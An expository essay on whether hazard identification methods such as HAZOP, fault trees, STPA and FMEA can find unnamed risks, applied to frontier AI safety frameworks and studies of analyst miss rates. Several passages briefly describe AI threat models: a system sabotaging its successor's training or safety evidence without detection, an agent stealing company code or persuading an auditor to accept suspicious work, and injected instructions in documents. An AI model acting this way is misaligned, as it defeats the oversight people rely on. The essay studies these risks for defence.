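# Whether Any Risk Identification Procedure Can Surface Hazards No One Has Yet Named

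## Hazard lists and what it means for one to be incomplete

Risk identification is the step in risk management where an organisation works out what could go wrong, before judging how likely each possibility is or deciding what to do about it. Nuclear plant operators and aircraft makers have done this for decades. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have done it since 2023, and many publish a short list of the dangers they identified, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. They test new models for these dangers and add safeguards when the results are worrying.

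A hazard missing from the list gets no test or safeguard designed for it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), which reviews every stage of risk management, includes identifying unknown and unprecedented risks among the problems still unsolved for AI.

### The basic terms

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, whether or not anyone has identified it. One example is an AI model's ability to coach a person with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues explain that safety standards use "hazard" only for things that are harmful by their nature, like high voltage or a pathogen, and use "risk source" for a wider class that includes poor data and unclear authority over decisions. The narrow usage would leave out too much for AI, so it is simpler to let "hazard" cover both.

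*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. In the example, those are the chance that somebody uses the model to start an outbreak and the number of people the outbreak would kill. The hazard exists whether or not anyone knows of it, but an estimate of the risk covers only the hazards that somebody thought to include.

A *threat model* is a described path from an AI system's abilities or behaviour to a specific harm. In the threat model considered here, a small group without specialist training gets access to the model, gets round its refusals, uses its advice to correct mistakes that would otherwise stop them, and releases the result. The attack fails if any step fails, so developers build their tests and safeguards around such paths.

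An organisation's *hazard list* is the set of hazards it has named and committed to assessing. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the example belongs under biological and chemical capabilities. That entry has a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model crosses the threshold when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could have done with the tools of 2021.

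A *risk identification procedure* is any repeatable method whose output is a set of named hazards. AI developers mostly rely on threat modelling. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two ways of doing this. Analysts may start with a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask how a model might enable it, or they may start with what the model can do and ask where that could lead. Both approaches identify the biological weapon hazard quickly, because biological attacks and laboratory skills were familiar long before anyone connected them to AI. Neither approach gives analysts a starting point when both the catastrophe and the ability are unfamiliar.

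### What developers track now

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which severe AI risks it tracks and what it does about them. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and the research organisation METR counted twelve frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply one to the EU's AI Office.

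The current lists overlap heavily. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and a joint category for AI research ability and misalignment (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned systems placed where they could commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research in fields such as AI. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It is studying five further areas, including a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. OpenAI also maintains a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. Its four categories are cyber offence,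 the four classes of weapon that Google lists, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Whether a hazard is on the list has practical consequences. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was its first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws across many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards. An unlisted hazard has no threshold, so it cannot trigger such a requirement.

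A hazard must be more than dangerous to get onto a list. OpenAI applies five criteria. The company must be able to identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm and to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Google derives its capability levels from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, and the Frontier Governance Framework covers only risks that are "foreseeable and material". A hazard that nobody has conceived of cannot meet these criteria, however severe it is.

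Such rules are defensible because without them a list would fill up with speculation, and a developer has only so many experts to assign. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to allow for realistic advances in capability without becoming too speculative, but concedes that they have little evidence for judging whether a path to harm is credible. The criteria are a reasonable way to choose among hazards that people have already proposed, but they don't help generate new proposals.

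### How a hazard comes to be missing

Some hazards are absent because a developer considered them and left them out. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) called a beta, tracked persuasion. The 2025 version lists persuasion neither as a tracked category nor as one under study, although "harmful manipulation" appears in the company's compliance document. A reader who saw only the 2025 list could not tell whether OpenAI had rejected persuasion or never thought of it. Hazards can also be absent because they fall below a document's threshold for harm. The Preparedness Framework limits "severe harm" to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas the compliance document starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so only the compliance document would cover a hazard likely to kill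 two hundred people.

Completeness also depends on how finely the list is divided. According to METR, the developer xAI used two broad headings, malicious use and loss of control. Headings that broad leave out very little, and an entry for "anything else" would leave out nothing, but nobody could test a model against it. The gaps that matter are therefore in the threat models, at the level of detail a developer needs to build an evaluation or a safeguard.

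A hazard may be missing from a list simply because the people who know of it work somewhere else. For example, OpenAI states that the development of nuclear weapons "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". A weapons scientist with a security clearance might see at once which piece of advice from a model would be dangerous. Analysts without clearance can write "nuclear" as a heading but can't fill in all the paths beneath it. OpenAI knows where this gap lies, but analysts often won't know that a hospital, a bank's fraud team or a rival company has already noticed something they have missed. Consultation and shared catalogues of AI risks help, though Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning from earlier researchers that such catalogues can give a misleading sense of completeness.

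In other cases, analysts have every concept they need to describe a hazard but have not combined them. In August 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The resulting hazard is that a capable model could use its tools to do damage in an unmonitored run that nobody had ranked as high-risk. Every term in that description was in ordinary use at the company. OpenAI does not say whether anyone there had raised the possibility beforehand. If someone had, the fault was a misjudged risk rather than a missing hazard, but the example still shows how little new thinking it can take to identify such a hazard. Ziosi and colleagues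 observe that many company frameworks concentrate on what models can do or tend to do, with less systematic attention to what a model can reach and how people deploy it, and combinations like this one are easy to overlook in those areas.

The hardest case is a hazard that nobody can describe because the concept needed to describe it does not exist yet. Before Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, even a diligent inspector could not have listed radiation among the dangers of a uranium mine. Doctors could see that miners fell ill but had no way to say what was in the rock. Examples have to come from the past, since anyone who could give a present-day one would already have the concept.

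A hazard can be new and still be describable. The Frontier Model Forum calls the risks of autonomous AI behaviour "entirely novel", without the precedents that exist for chemical weapons or cyberattack, yet developers describe those risks and write thresholds for them. The line between hazards no one has described and hazards no one can describe is also not sharp. In hindsight, a hazard tends to look as if anyone could have stated it, because the reader now has the words for it.

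An *unknown unknown* is, strictly, a hazard that nobody involved has conceived of. OpenAI's uncertainty about nuclear weapons does not qualify, because the company recognises the gap. People also use the phrase more loosely. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI called its own list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for unknown unknowns. It said it would follow relevant research, watch for misuse and keep reviewing whether the list needed a new category. These steps are sensible, but they mostly catch hazards that a researcher elsewhere has named or that an attacker has begun to exploit. Later frameworks included little more, and Stelling and colleagues scored most of the twelve they assessed near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

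### Finding, estimating and protecting

Suppose the biological example had never reached any list. To find it, a procedure would have to name the hazard before the harm occurred, using only what people knew at the time, and without burying it among thousands of other candidates that nobody had time to assess.

Whether the developer could have known how much was missing is a separate question. Suppose the developer had estimated the total yearly chance of a catastrophe from the listed hazards at one in a thousand. The unlisted hazards might add a tenth to that figure or multiply it by ten, and the calculation would not show which. Nuclear engineers call this problem completeness uncertainty. An estimate of the missing risk would be useful even without identifying any of the missing hazards, because a regulator could use it to justify requiring a wider safety margin.

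A safeguard designed without the hazard in mind might also have protected people from it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began to require stronger isolation for software that its models write and run. If the isolation holds, a model inside it cannot attack outside systems, even for a purpose that nobody anticipated. But isolation blocks only some routes to harm. It does nothing about the biological example, where the harm passes through a conversation with a user.

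People can be well protected even if a hazard list is incomplete, and a long, careful list is no evidence that little is missing from it.

### When the first failure cannot be undone

In most industries, an incomplete hazard list is tolerable because accidents reveal the missing hazards. When an aircraft crashes from a cause nobody had considered, investigators work out what happened and engineers add the cause to the list. The crash is terrible, but later passengers benefit from the lesson. Stelling and colleagues point out that safety practice in high-risk industries grew through this kind of gradual learning, and that irreversible or global harms, such as those from AI-enabled biological weapons or loss of control over autonomous systems, would remove the feedback it depends on.

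Developers already treat irreversibility as a reason to list a hazard. It is one of four features the Frontier Model Forum uses to identify risks that merit a framework, and the Forum adds that such risks typically lack adequate warning signs. Irreversibility also makes omitting a hazard especially harmful. Records of past incidents are a poor substitute for foresight about such hazards. Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which favour events that attract attention over those that are most likely or most severe, and no database can include an event that has not happened yet.

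An irreversible failure may also go unnoticed. Anthropic asks developers to argue that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, and it says that irreversible sabotage would generally be unnoticed. For instance, a system might tamper with its successor's training or with the evidence people use to judge whether the successor is safe. No crash would follow, so investigators would have nothing to examine until much later.

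Many AI failures are recoverable, and people can still learn from those after they happen. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring to runs it had not covered before. It could do so because the damage was limited and people found out.

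## How structured methods generate hazards on paper

Before engineers in older industries build a chemical plant or an aircraft, they look for unlisted hazards by working through a description of the design with a method that sets out which questions to ask and in what order. By contrast, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that AI developers' safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but describe no structured way of identifying hazards.

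### Checklists and guide words

The simplest structured method is a checklist. Analysts collect the hazards that earlier projects and accidents revealed and ask whether each one applies to the new system. This is quick and stops a team from repeating an old mistake, but the list can contain only hazards its compilers knew about.

Analysts can find more hazards with a checklist by combining its entries. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, recommends defining the conditions under which an AI system will operate, going through every category of condition, and considering the hazards that could arise when categories interact. A list of twenty conditions contains 190 pairs, and some may describe situations nobody has considered.

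Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. In a HAZOP, a team generates questions almost mechanically. The team divides a plant into sections, states the purpose of each, and lists the variables that describe it, such as flow, temperature and pressure. It then combines each variable with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than".

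For a pipe that carries an ingredient from a storage tank into a reactor, "no flow" and "more flow" are easy to think of. "Reverse flow" is less obvious, because nobody designed the pipe to run backwards, but it could happen if the pressure in the reactor rose above the pressure in the tank. Hot, reacting chemicals would then enter a tank that was never meant to hold them. The team skips combinations that mean nothing, such as "reverse temperature", and records possible causes, consequences and existing protections for the rest.

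HAZOP is hard to transfer to AI. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) set it aside in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* because it assumes well-defined parts with a clear design intent. A pipe has an intended flow and direction, but a language model that will attempt almost any request has no comparable short list of variables, each with a correct value.

### Working backwards from a harm

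To build a fault tree, analysts start with one unwanted outcome, the "top event", and ask what could directly cause it. They then ask the same question about each cause. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that AND and OR gates join the branches, so the tree shows which combinations of smaller events would be enough to cause the top event.

Suppose a software company wants to know how its AI coding agent could permanently destroy customer records. Something must delete the records, and the backups must also fail (F). The deletion could come from the agent's own mistake (M) or from an attacker's instruction hidden in a document that the agent reads (I). The tree then has a simple logical form:

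top event = (M or I) and F

Two combinations are sufficient, M with F and I with F. Engineers call these minimal cut sets and can estimate a probability for each. The tree also helps analysts find hazards, because they must keep asking what else could lead to the same result. Someone who asks this about the backups may realise that the agent has permission to delete them too, so a single mistake could be enough.

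A master logic diagram applies the same backwards reasoning more broadly. Nuclear engineers use one to list the starting events that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) will study. They put a general harm at the top, such as a release of radioactive material, and divide it into cases, level by level, until they reach events specific enough to analyse, such as a broken pipe or a loss of electrical power. For an AI company, the top entry might be "someone outside the company obtains the model", and the branches might be theft by an intruder, theft by an employee, accidental publication, and the model sending out a copy of itself.

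With either method, analysts find only the causes of harms they have already named. Even a perfect tree for "permanent loss of customer records" covers no other kind of harm. Carlucci and colleagues set fault trees aside partly because the trees trace a harm to failed components and a definite triggering event, whereas people might lose control of an AI system gradually, without any component failing.

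### STPA's four questions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding accidents that can happen even when every part works as specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software was supposed to shut off the engines when sensors on the spacecraft's legs signalled touchdown. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but nobody had included it in the software requirements, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. A list of components that might break would have missed this, because nothing broke. AI systems are open to the same kind of accident, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025).

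Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the states of the whole system that could lead to them. (STPA users reserve the word "hazard" for these states.) They then draw a diagram showing who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. Each command is a *control action*, whether it comes from a pilot, a manager or a piece of software. For every control action, the analysts ask whether it could lead to a hazard in any of four ways:

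- The controller does not take the action.
- The controller takes the action.
- The controller takes the action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops the action too soon or continues it for too long.

Leveson and Thomas apply these questions to an aircraft's automatic brakes. The brakes might fail to engage after landing, engage during take-off, engage too long after touchdown, or release before the aircraft has slowed enough. The handbook calls the four categories "provably complete". The reasoning is that a controller either takes an action or does not, and if it does, the problem must lie in the action itself (including its strength or direction), its timing or its duration.

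### A worked example with a coding agent

Imagine that the software company now applies STPA to its coding agent. Its analysts start with three hazards:

- **A:** Code reaches customers without an effective human check.
- **B:** The company loses or leaks customer data.
- **C:** The agent keeps working after an engineer has told it to stop.

The agent has five control actions. It can write code, run a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system), install a software package from outside the company, ask an engineer for approval, and submit a finished change for release. The first two come from the model that Carlucci and colleagues built, and the other three are imaginary additions. Five actions and four questions make twenty cells, ten of which might read as follows:

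| Agent's action | Not taken | Taken | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write code | | Writes code with a flaw that exposes data (B) | Writes code after an engineer has cancelled the task (C) | |
| Run a shell command | | Deletes live records while clearing out test files (B) | | Stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database (no match) |
| Install a package | Leaves out a security update (B) | Installs a package containing an attacker's code (B) | | |
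| Ask for approval | Makes a risky change without asking (A) | Asks about so many trivial changes that the engineer stops reading them (A) | Asks after making the change (A) | |
| Submit a change | | Submits a faulty change with tests too weak to reveal the fault (A) | | |

Nine of these entries match a hazard on the starting list, but the half-finished database move does not. Suppose an engineer presses the stop button because the agent is taking longer than expected, leaving half the customer records in the old database and half in the new one. Neither the old nor the new software can find every record, and staff may need days to restore the service. Yet the company has not lost or leaked any data, the agent obeyed the order, and no unchecked code has reached customers.

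Leveson and Thomas advise that an unsafe action with no matching hazard may mean the list is missing a hazard. The analysts would therefore add hazard D, in which live systems are in a state that staff can neither run nor quickly reverse. The stop button, their main protection against C, can cause D. A team that had asked only how the agent might misbehave could easily have missed D, because the agent does nothing wrong.

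The last step is to explain how the unsafe action could happen. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) offers a formal structure for these explanations, partly so that reviewers can find gaps in them. In the example, the engineer might see accurate information but not understand that interrupting the job is dangerous. The screen might show no progress, so that a slow job looks like a stuck one. A pause command might reach the agent but not the database, or the database might receive an instruction to undo the move but fail to carry it out. Each explanation suggests a different safeguard, such as adding a progress display or moving records in small, reversible batches.

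Hazard D was missing from the company's list, but it was not an unknown unknown in the strict sense. Database engineers have guarded against half-finished operations for decades, and Carlucci and colleagues had a similar hazard on their own starting list. The analysts found it because the grid made them consider two familiar things together, a long-running command and an early stop.

### Complete only for what is in the model

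The proof that the four categories are complete covers only the control actions in the diagram. If the diagram contains *n* actions, the analysts have 4*n* cells to consider, and no fifth kind of unsafe action exists for any of them. Suppose the coding agent can also leave notes for its later sessions, and a mistaken note could mislead them. If nobody put that action in the diagram, the grid has five rows instead of six, and nothing in it shows that four cells are missing.

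The hazards analysts find also depend on how they describe each action. Carlucci and colleagues examined seven control actions, five belonging to staff and two to the agent, and their table has no entries under duration for any of them, including shell commands. This is consistent with the method, because the duration question applies only to actions that continue over time. An analyst who treats a command as instantaneous can therefore skip the cell in which hazard D appeared, which an analyst thinking of a command that runs for hours would have to consider. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly produce different sets of hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which record each judgement so that others can challenge it.

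Even when the right cell exists, somebody has to think of the right circumstances. The handbook describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ships' movement disabled them, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. An STPA of the device would have included the question of when disabling a car could cause harm, but an analyst would still have had to think of ferries to answer it correctly.

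The list of losses also limits the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues name six losses, all to the developer, including intellectual property, revenue and control over its own infrastructure. They deliberately left out harms to wider society to keep the system boundary clear. This is reasonable for a study of AI agents working inside a company, but it means that nobody could find the biological weapon hazard this way, however carefully they filled in the cells. Drawing the boundary is especially hard for AI because companies build products on one another's models. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no standard way to list these dependencies, which creates blind spots where one company's system connects to another's.

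Adding "everything else" to any list of hazards makes it complete, because every hazard is either already on the list or not. "Shark attacks, and everything else" therefore covers as much as "biological weapons, and everything else". Such a list would be complete whatever dangers the world contained, so analysts cannot learn from its completeness which dangers exist. In information theory, learning that a statement is true conveys −log₂ *p* bits of information, where *p* is the probability that it was true, so a statement that is certain to be true (*p* = 1) conveys zero bits.

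Leveson and Thomas similarly warn against writing hazards such as "aircraft experiences unsafe flight," which covers every case but does not specify what would make a flight unsafe. Analysts who wrote hazards like this went on to miss important cases. A complete division is useful when each part gives people something definite to look for. Dividing hazards into "the system fails at its task" and "the system succeeds at its task and causes harm by doing so" does this, because it directs attention to harmful successes that people searching for malfunctions would miss.

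### What the methods have found in AI systems

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, claim that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, and that it can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development. Their examples fit the looser sense of that phrase, meaning problems that a project team would otherwise have discovered only in operation. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to find defects in the company's services. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging evidence from a working system, although it concerns the reliability of ordinary software.

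Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside a company and might try to steal its code. The analysis identified human and organisational causes as well as technical ones. In one scenario, the security team detects an attempted theft but delays shutting the agent down because of competitive pressure to finish a project. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor to accept suspicious work. A capability threshold is unlikely to reveal the first problem, which concerns the security staff's authority and has little to do with the model's abilities.

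Mylius acknowledges that the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The analysis began with eighteen hazards from an assumed threat model and examined only one, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company, so it found new causes of a harm that was already on the list.

Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods. One was a review of who controls what, according to developers' published documents. In these documents they found someone who can widen the internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the power to narrow it. The other, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is a way of studying how ordinary variation in everyday work can add up to a dangerous result. They used it to identify a hazard in which code and tests written by an agent accumulate until reviewers judge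 its later work by them. Any systematic bias in the agent could then enter the tests that are supposed to catch it. Testing the model alone would not reveal this, because the problem develops through months of normal use. The team worked from public documents and has not confirmed that any of these patterns occurs in practice.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses a taxonomy that divides the features of an AI system and its surroundings into capabilities, specialist knowledge, means of acting on the world, and the areas of life where harm could occur. Analysts take one feature at a time, imagine it at the highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harms become possible. They also consider how features might interact, and look separately at harms from competence and from incompetence.

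One result is that a hazard can grow without any improvement in the AI system. If a society becomes worse at telling true information from false, an existing model might do damage it could not have done before. Developers' capability thresholds would not reflect the change. But some of the taxonomy's entries are already familiar. Wisakanto and colleagues show how analysts could take phishing from a catalogue of known cyberattacks and derive an AI version with messages tailored to each victim, a danger people had discussed for years. They accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. They say the method can identify hazards that people understand but have overlooked, as well as recognised gaps in knowledge. For unknown unknowns, they recommend repeated assessment and an ample safety buffer.

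Twenty-two experts at a workshop organised by Jackson and colleagues reached a similarly cautious view of risk modelling in general. The organisers report that there is no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is sufficient, and they conclude that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk.

Language models can produce scenarios much faster than people can. Carlucci and colleagues had one suggest explanations for each unsafe action in their table, which produced about 250 scenarios, and a separate instance grouped these into about 30 types. In one type, a person or monitoring system observes an AI system accurately but uses a definition of a threat that leaves out the harm taking place. This is the problem of the unlisted hazard, and like "everything else", it does not identify which harm is missing. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a language model's help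 can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage. The number of scenarios also does not show how many of them human analysts would have missed.

Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using language models to suggest hazards, with people selecting from the results. Jackson and colleagues raise two concerns about using language models in place of human experts to estimate risks: the answers depend heavily on the training data, and having AI systems assess the dangers of similar systems is somewhat circular. Both concerns plausibly apply to suggesting hazards too, since a model's output will readily include dangers that many people have written about. How analysts set the task may matter just as much. When they ask a model only to explain the unsafe actions in a finished table, the task doesn't include looking for an action, person or outside system that is missing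 from the diagram.

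## How many hazards trained analysts miss

Even with a good method, analysts may produce a hazard list with large gaps. Since the 1970s, researchers have measured those gaps by deleting hazards from a list to see who notices, comparing analyses with accidents, and having separate teams analyze the same system.

### Removing branches from a fault tree

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some participants saw a version without three of the named branches. Everyone had to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and say how many each branch had caused. The instructions warned that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

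People who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 7.8% of the delays, and gave the starting system, ignition and mischief 39.0% between them. Anyone whose diagram lacked those three branches should therefore have given "all other problems" about 46.8%. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, set out what people did instead:

| Participants | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if they had allowed for the gap |
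|---|---|---|---|
| 93 lay people | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 lay people | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 lay people | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People assigned most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could see. For example, the share of delays they attributed to the battery rose from 26% to 43% in the first lay group with a pruned tree.

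On the same pruned tree, the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while lay people moved only 16%, although the groups of mechanics were small. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people, which is a little harsh. A later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

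Omissions can also distort an estimate of the total risk. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree gave a lower estimate of the chance that a car would fail to start for any reason. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a cause seemed more important when they split its branch in two, so how a list divides familiar hazards may affect how much attention each one gets.

Participants may have trusted the researchers to include the main causes. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this explanation and two others, that people struggle to think of the missing causes and that "all other problems" is an ambiguous label. The same three problems may affect experts who review a company's hazard list, so their impression that the list is complete is weak evidence that it is.

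### Comparing analyses with accidents

The fault tree experiment tested whether people notice a gap in someone else's list. To test the lists analysts write themselves, researchers need an independent record of what can go wrong, and accident reports are the obvious choice.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a databank. They then judged which contributing factors analysts would have identified by applying four methods, including HAZOP, to the whole plant. The methods would have revealed 55% of the factors overall, with 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misreadings of the process state were the hardest to identify.

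These figures may make the methods look better than they are, because Suokas and Pyy already knew what had gone wrong when they judged whether a method would have revealed it. They also expected the methods to cover management and information mostly in general terms, without identifying the specific failure. When Mylius and Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to AI companies, they found many of their new causes in this area, which suggests a developer relying on older methods would have missed some of them.

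Hospitals have run similar comparisons on real analyses. They mostly use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team goes through a process step by step and asks how each step could fail, how severe the effects would be and whether anyone would notice. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes a team of seven at a British cancer centre that analysed lung radiotherapy in about 30 hours of staff time and listed 36 possible failures. The list did not cover 13 (34%) of the 38 incidents that staff had reported in the same service over two years.

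Nine of those 13 were delays or problems with appointment times, two were failures to take a required weekly image, and one was a failure to tell a patient that the aim of treatment had changed. Only the remaining one was unusual, a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable. The service was already running when the team analysed it, so its members could have remembered some of the incidents they were meant to predict. None of the 38 incidents was worse than minor, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the team had foreseen the failures that could kill someone.

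Another hospital study, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared FMEA results for two antibiotics with 22 reported incidents. The teams had identified the type of failure in 13 of them (59%). Of the nine they missed, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route of administration. Omitted doses are a familiar problem, so anticipating them would hardly have required a new concept. The teams' probability scores also had little relationship to how often staff reported each failure.

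*Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers* cites evidence from around the world that workers fail to recognise a large proportion of the hazards on building sites, even after safety training and formal analyses of each job. Many of these hazards are in plain view, such as an unguarded edge or a trailing cable, so a lack of information about the system cannot be the whole explanation.

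### Hazards outside the reference list

All these studies score analysts against hazards that somebody eventually named, usually because something went wrong. Suppose people have named *M* hazards of a system, by any means, and that a team of analysts found a proportion *c* of them. Suppose there are also *U* hazards that nobody has named. The team's real coverage is then:

*c* × *M* / (*M* + *U*)

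This is lower than *c* whenever *U* is above zero. If *c* is 55%, as in the Finnish study, and there is one unnamed hazard for every two named ones, real coverage is about 37%. The one-to-two ratio is made up, and we can't estimate the true ratio from a comparison with accident reports, because the comparison contains no information about *U*.

The measured value of *c* can also be too high or too low, because accident reports contain mostly frequent, minor events. Analysts may be worse at foreseeing rare, severe ones, or better, since treating the wrong patient is easier to imagine than a muddled appointment system. The total number of missed hazards must be higher than these studies report whenever *U* is above zero, but the miss rate for severe hazards that people have already named could be higher or lower than the published figures.

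### Two teams, one system

Comparing two teams' hazard lists doesn't require a record of accidents. If a method leaves little to the analysts' judgement, separate teams using it on the same system should produce nearly the same list.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues ran such a test in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two teams, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, worked on the same day with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. One team spent two hours on a structured "what if" exercise and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a version of FMEA designed for healthcare and found 72. Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other.

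Together, then, the teams had found roughly a hundred different risks or more, and neither had found much above two-thirds of them. There was also little overlap between their lists and the risks that staff had already identified through investigations of past incidents, interviews and board meetings. The true agreement may have been lower still, since the facilitators ran the second session with the first fresh in their minds. (Statisticians can use this kind of overlap to estimate how many hazards both teams missed, a technique called capture-recapture.)

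The two teams used different methods, so the design cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people. But Potts and colleagues also describe an earlier test where two groups applied ordinary FMEA to the same process. The groups drew similar maps of the process, yet few risks appeared on both lists. Suokas (1985), in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, had independent analysts examine the same object and traced many of the omissions to the search itself, which in HAZOP worked more like rules of thumb than an algorithm.

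Deciding whether two entries describe the same risk also takes judgement. When two of the researchers in the warfarin study first compared the lists, their agreement on what matched was only moderate (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They had to add a category for partial matches, such as "unaware of patient transport needs" on one list and a failure to identify "special requirements" on the other. A stricter standard for matching would have reduced the reported overlap. The same uncertainty affects any claim about whether a list contained a given hazard.

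Potts and colleagues conclude that no method can be relied on alone. Most analysts still use only one. Of the 62 studies in the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used a single method and 12 used two.

STPA, a newer method, might close some of the gap. Leveson and Thomas, as noted earlier, claim that it always outperforms the older ones. Teikari, who reviewed STPA and three older methods for the Finnish research centre VTT in 2014, gives this claim some support, reporting that in some systems STPA revealed faults the older methods had overlooked. But in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues concluded that the two methods gave similar results on a car's forward collision avoidance system. STPA is probably worth adding to an older method, but there is less evidence for using it as a replacement, and neither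 result shows what STPA and the older methods both missed.

### How much of the field each AI list covers

For AI, researchers have compared published lists of risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects documents that classify the risks of AI, then lists every risk each one names. Its March 2026 version takes 1,725 entries from 74 documents and sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, which range from unfair discrimination to AI systems pursuing goals of their own.

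The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. Only two documents mention the welfare of AI systems, and only 7% mention risks that arise when several AI systems interact. These gaps are worse than they first appear because Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single industry or a single category of risk. The remaining documents were meant to classify AI risks broadly, although some covered only one kind of system, such as language models.

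Covering a subdomain is also an easy test to pass. One subdomain includes cyberattacks, weapons development and mass harm, so an author who mentioned malware but never thought of pathogens could still get credit for covering it.

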